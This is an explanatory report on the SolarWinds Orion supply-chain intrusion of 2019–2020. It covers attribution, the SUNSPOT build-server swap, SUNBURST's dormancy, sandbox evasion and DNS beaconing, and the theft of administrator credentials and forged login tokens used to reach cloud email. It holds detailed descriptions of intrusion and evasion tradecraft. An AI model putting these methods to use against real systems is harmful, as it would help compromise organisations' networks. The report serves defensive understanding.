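# The SolarWinds intrusion into US government agencies, 2019–2020, and what it implies for frontier AI labs

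## What was the SolarWinds intrusion?

The SolarWinds intrusion was an espionage operation in which Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, entered US government agencies and private companies through software they had bought. The software was Orion, which customers used to monitor and manage their computer networks, and its maker was the Texas company SolarWinds. Between 2019 and 2020, the SVR's hackers broke into SolarWinds and hid malware in Orion updates, which the company then sent to customers. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received an infected update. The hackers then chose a much smaller number of them, including the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, and manually broke further into their networks. The operation did not become public until December 2020.

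Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also run commercial and open-source software that they did not write. We need to understand the SolarWinds intrusion before we can judge whether the labs could resist a similar one.

### Why Orion was worth breaking into

A large organisation runs thousands of servers, routers and cloud services, and its administrators need to know which of them are failing. Orion collected that information in one place and could also change the devices' settings, so it had to be able to log in to them. In December 2020, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps defend civilian government networks, published an alert titled *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*. It said that administrators commonly gave Orion "pervasive privileges" and that the product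 normally worked through a large number of highly privileged accounts. Because Orion already held the passwords, an intruder who controlled it had little need to break into the other machines one at a time.

Like Orion, antivirus, remote-access and IT management products need deep access to do their jobs. Many request more than they need by default, so that they will work on any customer's network. CISA's *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021) notes that customers often accept these defaults without looking into them.

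### Why customers installed the updates

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. A build server turns source code into the finished program a vendor ships. The vendor then adds a cryptographic mark to the program, a step called code signing. Before installing the program, a customer can check the mark to confirm that the program came from the vendor and has not changed since the vendor signed it.

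The signature check can detect changes made to a program after it is signed, but not before. The SVR's hackers used a program on the build server, which investigators named SUNSPOT, to insert their code into Orion while the server was assembling it. SolarWinds then signed the result with its genuine certificate, so the tainted update looked to customers like any other SolarWinds update.

The hackers had added a backdoor, a malicious program that can give an intruder remote access to an infected computer. This definition comes from *Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (D'Souza, 2021), testimony to Congress from a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO). FireEye, the security firm that found the backdoor, called it SUNBURST.

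Customers had good reason to install updates quickly, because updates close security holes, and a customer who holds one back stays exposed to everyone who knows about the hole. Even in its alert about the intrusion, CISA recommended that organisations rebuilding Orion install all later updates within 48 hours of release. Few agencies could check updates themselves. D'Souza testified that 20 of 23 civilian agencies that GAO reviewed in 2020 had no organisation-wide procedures for detecting counterfeit or compromised technology before using it. Such procedures might not have helped much here, because the update's signature was authentic, but their absence shows how far the government relied on its vendors' assurances.

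A supply-chain attack reaches its targets through a product or supplier they trust. In 2017 Russian hackers targeting Ukraine spread the destructive NotPetya malware through tax software popular there, and the damage spread to shipping, finance and healthcare around the world. Attackers can also use open-source code. In 2018 researchers found 12 malicious packages in the main public library of Python code, some named with misspellings of a popular package's name so that programmers who mistyped it would install them. Planting such packages takes little effort, but tampering with a vendor's own updates usually takes skill and long commitment. CISA therefore considered well-resourced groups, such as those run by states, the most likely to attempt it on a scale that threatens national security.

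### The operation in dated steps

- January 2019: the earliest known entry into SolarWinds' network. The company at first put the date at 4 September 2019. Its chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, moved it back in May 2021, and GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) adopts the earlier date on the strength of that account.
- September to November 2019: a trial run. The hackers inserted test code into Orion builds, and the October 2019 release SolarWinds shipped appears to have carried some of it to customers.
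- 20 February 2020: the hackers began inserting SUNBURST itself. Intrusions at government agencies and companies followed by March at the latest, according to CISA.
- June 2020: still undetected, they removed their code from SolarWinds' systems, as TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019* recounts. The copies that customers had already installed stayed where they were.
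- November 2020: FireEye detected an intruder in its own network, by the firm's account in GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021).
- 11 and 12 December 2020: FireEye traced the trouble to Orion's updates and warned SolarWinds' then chief executive, Kevin Thompson. The National Security Council held an emergency meeting on the Saturday, according to the day-by-day record in ChannelE2E's *SolarWinds Orion Hack*.
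- 13 December 2020: FireEye and SolarWinds went public, and CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion or power it down.
- 16 December 2020: the White House's National Security Council activated a group to coordinate the government's response.
- 5 January 2021: the agencies in that group called the hackers "likely Russian in origin".
- 15 April 2021: the White House formally named the SVR and imposed sanctions.

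The name "SolarWinds" does not fit the whole operation. CISA investigated victims that did not use Orion, or whose copy showed no sign of abuse, and found that in some cases the hackers had got in by guessing passwords or through poorly secured administrator accounts. Brandon Wales, then CISA's acting director, told the *Wall Street Journal* that "this campaign should not be thought of as the SolarWinds campaign". The name has stuck, however, and Orion was still the route to most of the known victims.

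### The emergency directive and the coordination group

According to SC Media's *Disconnect or power down*, CISA issued its order on the evening of Sunday, 13 December, after Reuters reported that hackers had taken information from the Treasury and the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration. US law lets CISA, under authority delegated by the Secretary of Homeland Security, direct civilian agencies to act on their own systems when a serious threat appears. That authority does not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or designated national security systems, so the order did not apply to them.

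CISA's *Mitigate SolarWinds Orion Code Compromise* required agencies to disconnect or switch off affected versions of Orion immediately and to report by noon on Monday that they had done so. CISA knew of no other remedy. It told agencies not to reinstall Orion, even with a patch from SolarWinds, until it gave further guidance. Agencies with the expertise first had to copy the memory of the machines running Orion, because powering them down would destroy that evidence. Agencies also had to assume that the hackers had compromised every machine Orion monitored, rebuild those machines, and replace every password Orion used or stored. Disconnecting Orion meant losing a tool they used to monitor their own networks at the height of the emergency.

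On 6 January 2021 CISA issued more specific guidance, which sorted networks by what had happened on them. An agency that had never run a tainted version could keep using Orion, updated and better secured. If an agency's tainted copy had made only its first automatic contact with the hackers, the agency could rebuild and resume after a forensic investigation. If there was evidence that the hackers had gone further, the agency had to keep the machines disconnected until it had consulted CISA. The National Security Agency (NSA) examined a new version of Orion and verified that the known malicious code was gone. CISA still warned of some risk, because the hackers had long had access to Orion's code and build process and were well placed to know of flaws that nobody else had found. CISA retired the directive in January 2026, along with nine others. TechRadar's *10 emergency directives retired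 as CISA declares them redundant* lists all ten.

The coordination group, formally a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, divided the work according to agencies' existing responsibilities. The FBI identified victims and gathered evidence on the culprits. CISA helped the owners of affected networks and shared technical information with them, while the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinated the intelligence agencies and the NSA provided expertise. The group lasted until April 2021, according to GAO's *Hacks Bring New Urgency to Moves by Congress and Agencies* (2022). The agencies told GAO that working with private companies had made the response more efficient, but that sharing information with one another was often slow and difficult, and that uneven record-keeping had limited the evidence they could collect.

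### Who did it

Within days of the first reports, the *Washington Post* linked the intrusions to APT29, a common name for the SVR's hacking group, well before the government named the SVR. On 19 December, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo publicly blamed Russia, while President Trump said he was sceptical. The first considered government view was CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), which all four agencies in the coordination group issued on 5 January. The agencies said that an actor "likely Russian in origin" was responsible for most or all of the intrusions and that the purpose was to gather intelligence, but they did not name a Russian agency. The security firm DomainTools pointed out at the time that the only substantive links to the SVR had come through leaks to the media, and that private security companies had largely stayed out of the debate over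 attribution.

On 11 January, Kaspersky published evidence of a possible link to a different hacking group, Turla, which Estonian authorities tie to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Kaspersky's researchers had found similarities between SUNBURST and Kazuar, an older backdoor that they had seen used alongside Turla's tools. Both backdoors wait unusually long between contacts with their operators (12 to 14 days for SUNBURST, two to four weeks by default for Kazuar) and use the same formula to pick the exact moment. They also generate an identifier for each victim in a similar way. A more telling similarity is how they conceal words in their code. Both convert the words into numbers with a well-known public function, FNV-1a, and then add the same non-standard final step, though each uses a different constant in it.

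Kaspersky's researchers thought three such coincidences were suspicious but stressed that none of the code was identical. The same group might have written both programs, or SUNBURST's developers might have borrowed ideas from Kazuar. Both groups could have had the same supplier, or a programmer could have moved from one group to the other. SUNBURST's developers could also have planted the similarities to shift the blame. The dates are some evidence against that last explanation. The extra step was in SUNBURST by February 2020, but the earliest version of Kazuar in which the researchers found it dated from around November of that year. As far as anyone can tell, Kazuar did not yet have the step when a forger would have needed to copy it. However, the waiting formula and the identifiers were older, and anyone with a sample of Kazuar could have imitated them.

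Kaspersky declined to name a culprit, but it published enough detail for other researchers to check its comparison. Readers therefore had no need to discount the finding, as some probably did, on the grounds that the company is Russian and the US government had told its agencies to remove its products in 2017. The overlap is also easier to reconcile with the SVR's guilt than it first appears. Kaspersky's earlier research had suggested that APT29 was an umbrella for several actors, and that up to three of them had shared one of its tools. If the link to Turla did reflect common authorship, the blame would most likely pass to another Russian service.

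The Biden administration formally accused the SVR of the intrusion on 15 April 2021. The White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) cited the US intelligence community's "high confidence" in that attribution but gave none of the evidence behind it. The same day, the administration expelled ten people from Russia's diplomatic mission in Washington and sanctioned six Russian technology companies for supporting the intelligence services' hacking. These measures were part of a wider package that also responded to Russian interference in the 2020 election.

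Russia rejected the charge. The Record's *White House formally blames Russian intelligence service SVR for SolarWinds hack* notes that Russian officials had already disputed the early press reports in January. The British government endorsed the American finding in full, while the European Commission's statement blamed Russia but did not name the SVR. Neither the sanctions announcement nor Kaspersky's comparison offers public evidence linking the code to the SVR, so outsiders who attribute the intrusion to that agency, rather than just to Russia, have to rely largely on the word of governments that have seen the intelligence.

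## How did malicious code get into a signed update?

The SVR's hackers got SUNBURST into Orion by briefly replacing one source code file while the build server was compiling the code (turning it into a finished program). Investigators recovered SUNSPOT, the tool that made the swap, and can describe it in detail, but they know much less about how the hackers first got into SolarWinds.

### Getting into SolarWinds

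SolarWinds first dated the break-in to 4 September 2019 because its forensic teams had found no earlier suspicious activity, according to its post *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*. Cybersecurity Dive puts the hackers' first test on Orion eight days later, which would have left outsiders very little time to learn how the company built its main product. SolarWinds soon became unsure of that date. In a follow-up post, *Findings From Our Ongoing Investigations*, it confirmed that the hackers had scouted its systems before the test, but it could not yet say when they had arrived.

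By May 2021, SolarWinds had examined hundreds of terabytes of data and thousands of build systems, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That month, Ramakrishna told the RSA Conference, a large security industry event, that the hackers had been doing "very early recon activities" in January 2019, The Independent reported. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, also from May 2021, reports that the hackers had compromised employees' credentials and kept access to the development environment and internal systems, including the company's Microsoft Office 365 accounts, for at least nine months before the test release of October 2019. They therefore had access by January 2019.

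They may have entered even earlier. According to SolarWinds' follow-up post, the hackers habitually disabled audit logs, altered timestamps and deleted programs after use, so the lack of older traces is weak evidence that they were not there before then.

SolarWinds never established how the attackers first got in. In May 2021 it named three likely routes. The first was a zero-day vulnerability in another firm's application or device, which is a flaw that has no fix because its maker doesn't know about it. The second was brute-force password guessing, such as password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords against many accounts. The third was social engineering, such as a phishing email aimed at a particular employee. The company ruled out a known flaw that it had failed to patch, but it did not rule out some other method.

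The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, gave a more definite account in October 2023, when it sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors about the company's defences. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2023), the hackers used stolen credentials in January 2019 to log in to SolarWinds' virtual private network (VPN) from a device the company did not manage. The VPN gave staff an encrypted connection to the company's network from outside. A network engineer had warned managers in 2018 that it accepted any device, and that someone exploiting this could "basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late". The SEC alleges that SolarWinds did nothing to fix the problem in 2018 or 2019, although it could have blocked unmanaged devices at little or no cost with software it already had.

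The SEC's version is compatible with SolarWinds' list, because the hackers could have stolen the VPN credentials through phishing or password spraying. The SEC called the VPN login only the "earliest confirmed access" and allowed that the hackers might have got in earlier by other means. The allegation never went to trial. In November 2025 the agency dropped the case with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) gives no reason except the agency's discretion, so the dismissal is not evidence for or against the VPN account.

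The most notorious explanation, the password "solarwinds123", is less convincing. NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* includes an account from Vinoth Kumar, a security researcher in Bangalore, who said he had found the password on a public message board and that it opened a server holding SolarWinds software. Brown replied that an intern had shared the password, that it belonged to a file-transfer site with no link to the company's main account system, and that it had nothing to do with the intrusion. SolarWinds had an obvious interest in saying so, but customers received SUNBURST through the company's own builds, and a password to an outside file-transfer site would not, on its own, have let anyone alter those builds.

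Investigators know more about what the hackers did once inside. They took over a SolarWinds email account and used it to get into the accounts of targeted employees in business and technical roles. They then used employees' credentials to reach the environment where SolarWinds developed Orion. The SEC alleges that the hackers used several accounts with administrator rights, switched off antivirus software and moved freely between the corporate and development parts of the network. They also created and moved files that SolarWinds believes contained Orion's source code, although it could not recover the contents. If the company is right, the hackers could have studied the code before changing it.

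### The harmless trial

Accounts differ on when the 2019 trial run took place, partly because it lasted for weeks. NPR dates the first test code to 12 September, SolarWinds usually refers to October, the month of the affected release, and the SEC gives November.

Adam Meyers, who led the investigation for CrowdStrike, a security firm working for SolarWinds, told NPR that the test code only checked whether the computer had a 32-bit or a 64-bit processor and returned a zero or a one. The hackers wanted to know whether they could change Orion without SolarWinds noticing and have the change appear in the version that customers downloaded. They could have tested this with a real backdoor, but its discovery would have hurt them much more. A developer who found the processor check might have been puzzled, but would have had little reason to suspect a foreign intelligence service.

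The hackers seem to have stayed inside SolarWinds after the trial, though they may have left the build alone for the five months in which NPR says they "disappeared". The SEC alleges that from about December 2019 they took some 7 million emails from more than 70 employees, including IT and security staff. Reading the security staff's email would have helped them learn whether anyone had noticed the trial.

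### How SUNSPOT made the swap

The main account of the tool is CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, which the firm published in January 2021 after examining one of SolarWinds' build servers. CrowdStrike found a copy of the tool with a timestamp suggesting that the hackers built it on 20 February 2020, the day they began inserting SUNBURST. SolarWinds described the February tool as an "updated version", so an earlier version probably made the autumn changes.

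The hackers set SUNSPOT to run whenever the build server started up, and gave it a name resembling that of an ordinary Windows component. It then worked through these steps:

1. Every second, it searched the list of running programs for MSBuild, the Microsoft tool that SolarWinds used to build Orion. Checking this often let it act before the compiler had read the source code.
2. When it found MSBuild, it read that program's memory to recover the command that had launched it, and looked there for the location of the Orion project. If MSBuild was building something else, SUNSPOT left it alone.
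3. It located one source file, InventoryManager.cs, and checked it against a stored fingerprint, or hash. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and even a small change to the file produces a different one. SUNSPOT checked the hackers' replacement file in the same way.
4. If both hashes were right, it saved a backup of the genuine file and put the replacement in its place, under the same name.
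5. It waited while MSBuild compiled the replacement along with the rest of Orion.
6. When MSBuild had finished, it restored the genuine file and deleted the backup.

The two hash checks were meant to keep SUNSPOT from breaking the build. SUNSPOT stored the replacement file encrypted, and if decryption had gone wrong, it might have passed garbled code to the compiler. If a SolarWinds developer had edited InventoryManager.cs after the hackers prepared their version, that version might no longer have fitted the rest of Orion. Either problem could have made the build fail, and developers investigate failed builds. If either check had failed, SUNSPOT would have skipped the swap. Any edit to the genuine file would therefore have stopped the attack until the hackers prepared a new version, but they evidently preferred that to being caught.

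Compilers also warn about code that works but looks questionable, and a new warning in a familiar file might have led someone to inspect it. The hackers therefore used standard instructions to turn compiler warnings off before their added code and back on after it. These instructions later gave CrowdStrike's analysts a hint about which parts of the file the hackers had edited. To start the backdoor, the hackers added a few lines to an existing Orion function. These lines ran the backdoor in the background and discarded any error it caused when starting, which made a visible fault in Orion less likely.

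CrowdStrike found the same caution elsewhere in the tool. Killing SUNSPOT halfway through a swap could have left the source code in a mess, so its developers apparently added a quiet way to stop it, using a signal that made it finish any swap in progress and then exit. SUNSPOT also kept an encrypted log, disguised as a file from the software company VMware, in which most errors appeared only as step numbers. The log's encryption key also occurs in several popular video games, and CrowdStrike thought the hackers might have picked it to make scanning for it impractical.

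The hackers had also removed clues to their identity. Meyers told NPR that his team decrypted about 3,500 lines of code, hoping to find programmers' comments in Cyrillic or Mandarin, but somebody had "washed" it. CrowdStrike reported that SUNBURST's source code had no developer comments and only generic variable names.

Little of SUNSPOT's design was specific to Orion. The copy that CrowdStrike found replaced a single file, but SUNSPOT could replace several, and Meyers said that the hackers could have reconfigured it for any number of other products. SolarWinds searched more than 70 of its other products and tools for SUNBURST and did not find it.

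Customers first received SUNBURST in March 2020. SolarWinds released three affected versions of Orion between March and June, according to *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (2021), submitted to the Senate Intelligence Committee. CISA lists version 2020.2 and its first hotfix among them. Kiuwan, a maker of code-checking tools, reports that the hackers removed their code on 4 June. Later versions of Orion did not contain SUNBURST. According to the SEC, the hackers kept logging in through the VPN until about November.

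### One file, from the repository to the customer

We can see why SolarWinds' ordinary checks did not expose the swap by following InventoryManager.cs through a single build in the spring of 2020.

The file starts in the source code repository, which stores the official version of the code and a history of changes to it. Soon after the discovery, SolarWinds said that the flaw was not evident in Orion's source code, and its later investigation concluded that the hackers had not modified the repository. A colleague reviewing the file there, or an automated scan of the repository, would therefore have examined only genuine code. If the hackers had edited the official version, they would probably have left an entry in the change history, and any developer who later worked on the file could have noticed their code.

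The build server worked from its own copy of the source code, which was still genuine when the build began. Software companies commonly audit their code just before a build, Meyers told NPR, and the hackers timed the swap to come after that. SUNSPOT detected MSBuild within about a second of its starting and replaced a source file on the server with a version containing the backdoor. An engineer who opened the file during the build would have seen the hackers' additions, with a backup of the original beside it. SUNSPOT restored the original when the build ended, so comparing the server's copy with the repository that evening would have shown no difference.

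The build log would not have helped much either. MSBuild had compiled a file with the right name and folder without an error, and the hackers had suppressed any warnings their additions might have caused. Build logs normally record the names of source files but not their contents, so an entry for the tainted file would have looked like one for the real file.

SolarWinds signed the compiled program with the backdoor already inside it. To sign a program, a publisher calculates its hash and uses a secret key to produce a signature from the hash. The customer's computer calculates the hash again and uses a matching public key to check it against the signature. SolarWinds and its customers calculated the hash from the same tainted program, so the check passed. Customers had no copy of the genuine build to compare it with.

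Finding the backdoor in the file itself required examining the finished program. FireEye did this in December 2020 by decompiling Orion, or turning it back into something close to readable source code. SolarWinds could have compared its releases with its source code before shipping them, and Ramakrishna told the Senate committee that the company was adding this check.

### What the signature proved

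A valid signature proved only that someone had signed that exact program with SolarWinds' key and that nobody had altered it since, and both were true of the tainted update.

The signature did not prove that the program matched the source code SolarWinds' developers had written, that the build server was free of intruders, or that anyone at the company knew what was in the update. Meyers compared the trick to slipping a razor blade into a peanut butter cup just before the machine seals the packet. The seal is authentic and unbroken, so inspecting it would not reveal the blade.

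Signature checks could not distinguish good versions of Orion from bad ones afterwards either, because SolarWinds had signed both. Ramakrishna testified that the company's priorities included re-signing all its products with new certificates. He also planned to build Orion in several independent environments and compare the results, because code signing had "proven to be inadequate".

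## How did the attackers move from Orion to email accounts?

SUNBURST gave the SVR's hackers access to customers' networks, but the email they wanted was often in Microsoft's cloud service, Office 365 (also called Microsoft 365). To reach it, they picked a few victims from the thousands that had installed the backdoor, stole administrators' credentials on those victims' networks, then posed as legitimate users of the cloud service.

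### What SUNBURST did before reporting in

FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) was the first detailed public analysis of the backdoor, SUNBURST. Once Orion had loaded the tainted file, SUNBURST compared the file's date with the current date and stayed inactive until 12 to 14 days had passed. Automated malware tests usually run a program for minutes or hours, so most would have ended before the backdoor became active. An administrator who noticed something odd after the delay would also have had less reason to connect it with the update.

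SUNBURST also checked that it was running inside Orion and that the computer belonged to an organisation's managed Windows network, which an analyst's isolated test machine often does not. SUNBURST then compared the computer's running programs, services and drivers with lists of security and analysis tools. The lists held only hashes of the tools' names, so FireEye's analysts had to hash candidate names until some matched. If SUNBURST found a listed program or driver, it stopped and tried again later. If it found a listed security service, it disabled the service by changing a Windows setting, then waited again before continuing.

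The backdoor hid its progress records in one of Orion's existing settings files, and it later disguised its messages as traffic from the Orion Improvement Program, a genuine part of the product. Before contacting the hackers, it looked up a real SolarWinds address to check that the computer could reach the internet.

### How a name lookup identified the victim

To reach a named machine on the internet, a computer looks up that machine's numeric address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. Other servers forward the query until it reaches one run for the domain's owner. A computer can therefore send the owner a message in the name it looks up, without ever connecting to the owner's server directly.

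The hackers had prepared a domain for this purpose. DomainTools found that they acquired it in December 2019, probably after a previous owner let it expire, and that its name resembled that of a cloud hosting service. They had it ready on 27 February 2020, a week after they began inserting SUNBURST into Orion.

SUNBURST generated names under that domain and looked them up. Each name contained an identifier for the computer and an encoded copy of the name of the organisation's internal network, followed by labels that resembled the names of a cloud provider's data centre regions. In the logs, these names looked like the jumbled machine names that cloud services commonly use. Organisations often name their internal networks after themselves, so the hackers could decode the name and often tell whose network they were in. SUNBURST waited a random time between lookups, from one minute to two hours,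 and up to nine hours after an error.

Anyone who worked out the encoding could read the names too. The network forensics firm Netresec used the DNS records in *Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified*, which lists a lookup from 22 July 2020 that decodes to the internal network name of Qualys, a security company. These records can show which networks the hackers selected, but not what they did there or whether they took anything.

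### How the hackers chose whom to pursue

The hackers could answer each lookup with a command. A DNS reply normally contains the address the computer asked for, but SUNBURST treated certain ranges of addresses as commands. Netresec's *Finding Targeted SUNBURST Victims with pDNS* lists three ranges that moved the backdoor to its next stage, in which it would accept the name of a second server. Sandin and Ware, writing for the network security company Infoblox, describe this as a switch from a passive mode that used only DNS to an active mode in which the hackers could send detailed commands over an encrypted web connection.

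Most victims never reached the active stage. Netresec cites a FireEye diagram in which the decision to proceed depended on whether the victim's internal network name made it "interesting to attack". The hackers had good reason to be selective. Every further intrusion produced activity that somebody might notice, and one discovery could expose the backdoor at all the other customers, as FireEye's discovery eventually did.

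Other replies, including addresses reserved for private networks, told SUNBURST to shut down permanently. A test laboratory may return such an address for every lookup to keep malware away from the real internet. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector*, its main alert on the intrusions, describes this behavior as an attempt to detect analysis environments.

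Microsoft, FireEye and the domain registrar GoDaddy later arranged for the hackers' domain to return an address on the backdoor's shutdown list. By 15 December 2020, any copy of SUNBURST that looked up the domain would switch itself off. CISA warned that this would not remove the hackers from networks where they had already moved on to other servers.

In January 2021, Microsoft estimated that the hackers spent about a month choosing victims and preparing tools, and probably began working by hand on victims' networks in May 2020. CISA dates the earliest intrusions to March 2020 or earlier. SUNBURST can hardly have produced activity that early, because SolarWinds signed the first tainted updates in March and the backdoor then stayed dormant for nearly two weeks. CISA may have counted the installation of the update as an intrusion, or it may have included victims breached by other methods.

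Microsoft suggests that the hackers may have had enough interesting targets by June, when they removed their code from SolarWinds' build server.

### Separate tools for each victim

Once active, SUNBURST could collect information about the computer, copy and run files, and restart the machine. FireEye found that the hackers' replies to the malware looked like ordinary software data, with commands spread through them. CISA said it had been unable to confirm this technique independently.

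The hackers did not want to rely on SUNBURST for long. They used it to install Cobalt Strike, a commercial toolkit that security testers use to imitate intruders and that real intruders often misuse. In the cases Microsoft examined, the handover worked in this way:

1. SUNBURST wrote two files to the computer, a short script and a program that would load Cobalt Strike.
2. It changed a Windows setting so that the script would run the next time a common Windows component started.
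3. The hackers waited for Windows to start that component in the normal course of its work.
4. The script started the loader and then reversed the change to the setting.

Security software often traces a suspicious program back to the program that started it. Here it would have found an ordinary part of Windows rather than Orion. Microsoft concluded that the hackers were willing to lose Cobalt Strike if somebody found it, as long as they kept the more valuable backdoor.

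FireEye named one of the loaders TEARDROP, and the security firm Symantec found another, which it called Raindrop. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Releases New Info on SolarWinds Attack Chain* explains that SUNBURST installed TEARDROP, while Raindrop turned up elsewhere on networks where SUNBURST had already compromised at least one computer. The hackers therefore seem to have used one loader to enter a network and another to spread through it.

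They also prepared each copy separately. Microsoft found that no two of the Cobalt Strike copies it examined contacted the same domain, and that the hackers varied file names, folders, timestamps and archive passwords from one machine to the next. Defenders usually hunt for an intruder by searching for traces seen elsewhere, such as a file's hash or a server's address. Here, a trace from one computer would not have helped them find the hackers on another in the same network, let alone at another victim. Microsoft called this variation an "incredible effort" and said other intruders rarely attempted it.

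FireEye reported that the hackers also tailored their servers to each victim, giving them names copied from computers on the victim's network and mostly connecting from IP addresses in the victim's country. An administrator reading a list of remote logins would have seen a familiar machine name and, usually, a domestic address.

### Stealing administrators' credentials

Orion's privileged accounts gave the hackers a strong start, but the hackers still needed control of the wider network. In most organisations, a Microsoft system called Active Directory stores the list of users and controls what each may do. An intruder with administrator rights over it can act as almost anyone on the network.

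The hackers used several well-known methods to get and exploit such rights. Microsoft saw them use privileged accounts to pose as a directory server and request copies of the directory's data, including password data, from another server. They also collected encrypted login tickets for service accounts so they could guess those accounts' passwords on their own computers without triggering failed logins. They used a renamed copy of a legitimate search tool to help map users, computers and the connections between networks.

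Before an intensive session, the attackers switched off Windows' event logging, and they switched it back on afterwards. Before moving to another computer, they listed the programs on it and disabled certain security services. FireEye saw them briefly replace a legitimate program with their own, run it and put the original back, much as SUNSPOT had done with Orion's source code. They always used different credentials to move between computers from those they used to log in from outside.

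Once they had working remote logins, the hackers often deleted their backdoors. Someone who then searched the network for malware might have found none, because the hackers were logging in with real employees' credentials.

Kevin Mandia, then FireEye's chief executive, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in February 2021 that the hackers who entered FireEye through Orion first targeted the company's keys and tokens, bypassed its second-factor checks, and then turned to Office 365 (*Open Hearing*, 2022). He said they looked for particular people's emails and documents, "almost like they have collection requirements".

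### Why a forged token defeats passwords and second-factor checks

Suppose that Maria works at an agency that keeps its email in Office 365. The agency runs its own login server, using a Microsoft product called Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), so that staff can log in once and use many services. On a normal morning:

1. Maria tries to open her email, and Office 365 sends her to the agency's login server.
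2. The login server asks for her password and a code from her phone.
3. If both are right, the server writes a short statement, called a token, which identifies her as Maria and says that she has logged in. It signs the token with a secret key.
4. Office 365 checks the signature and opens her mailbox.

Office 365 relies on the agency's server to check Maria's password and code, and the signature is its only evidence that the server did so. If the hackers copy the signing key, they can skip those checks, which happen in step 2, and start at step 3. They write a token in Maria's name, sign it with the real key and send it to Office 365, which opens her mailbox.

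Changing Maria's password would not invalidate the forged tokens, so the agency would have to replace the signing key. Orion's code signing had a similar weakness, since in both cases the signature is valid and the recipient has no other way to check what was signed. The hackers got SolarWinds to sign the Orion code for them, but they signed the tokens themselves with the stolen key.

CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* confirms that the hackers could make claims about users to cloud services without anyone checking them against the organisation's login server. They first needed administrator rights on the victim's network to get the key for signing these claims. CISA believes that in at least one incident they used a variation, adding their own login system to those the victim's services trusted.

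The same idea worked against other login systems. CISA's alert describes a case, reported by the security firm Volexity, in which the victim protected its webmail with Duo, a second-factor product. The hackers had stolen a secret key that let them produce the browser cookie Duo normally issues after a successful check. The webmail server accepted the cookie as proof that the user had passed.

### How added credentials kept the mailboxes open

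Programs, like people, can have their own accounts and credentials on a cloud service. An organisation may, for example, let an archiving program read every mailbox and keep copies. No person is present when the program logs in, so nobody can type in a code from a phone.

The hackers used forged tokens to impersonate cloud administrators, then added their own credentials to existing applications. CISA found that they sometimes also gave an application extra permissions. In other cases they created a new application for a short time, possibly to make the changes harder to trace. They could then log in as the application and request mail through Microsoft Graph, an interface that lets programs fetch data from Office 365.

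These credentials had two advantages over a forged token. They would have kept working even after the victim replaced its signing key and reset every employee's password, unless someone also found and removed them. They also left little evidence, because the requests seemed to come from an application the organisation had approved.

CISA saw the hackers target the mailboxes of important staff, including IT and incident-response personnel, as they had at SolarWinds. It therefore told victims to discuss their investigations through channels outside the affected network, because the hackers might read any clean-up plans sent by email.

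The attackers usually got into the cloud without forging tokens, although forged tokens have become the best-known part of this stage. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2021), in *Strengthening the Nation's Cybersecurity*, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the company had notified 60 customers that the attackers had compromised them. He said the attackers had forged tokens in 15% of those cases, or about nine. In the other 85%, they had obtained Office 365 credentials by other means.

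Microsoft could see an intrusion only when it reached Office 365, so the count of 60 excludes victims whose attackers stayed on local servers or used another company's cloud. Smith still called the operation "at its core" an attack on identity. That description fits the evidence better than the narrower claim that the operation depended on forged tokens.

### Victims entered by other routes

Some of these victims never received a working backdoor from SolarWinds. In early 2021 CISA's Brandon Wales estimated that roughly 30% of the victims the agency had identified had no direct connection to SolarWinds, SecurityWeek reported. That 30% included government agencies and private companies.

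Some accounts overstated Wales's estimate, including Gizmodo's headline, *30% of ‘SolarWinds’ Hacking Victims Did Not Actually Use SolarWinds Software*. Victims that had Orion but showed no sign that anyone had exploited it could also reasonably count as having no direct connection. The estimate covers only the victims CISA knew about a few weeks into the investigation.

Smith testified that the hackers might have used up to a dozen ways into victims' networks over the previous year, including guessing passwords and going through other suppliers. He cited a report about Mimecast, an email security company. Hackers had abused one of its certificates to reach Microsoft accounts.

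In a statement quoted in Techzine's *DHS says SolarWinds hack was far more widespread than first thought*, Malwarebytes, a security firm that did not use SolarWinds' products, said that the same hackers had abused applications with privileged access to Office 365 and read a limited set of its internal emails. It found no evidence that they had entered its internal systems. This is hard to reconcile with Smith's testimony that every attack Microsoft had identified began on servers at an organisation's own premises, unless the hackers had first broken into another organisation with access to Malwarebytes' cloud accounts.

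CISA noted that an intruder who already has suitable cloud credentials can skip attacking the local network. The same group could therefore have gained access to the email of an organisation that had never used Orion or had removed it in time. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Detecting APT Activity from known TTPs* warned organisations not to assume they were safe just because they had never run an affected version.

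### The dispute over Microsoft's warning

In June 2024 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, published the account of Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft employee who said he had warned the company about forged tokens years before the intrusion. Harris said he found the weakness in AD FS after investigating a 2016 break-in at a large technology company. An intruder who controlled a customer's local login server could steal the signing key and enter the customer's cloud accounts, leaving little trace.

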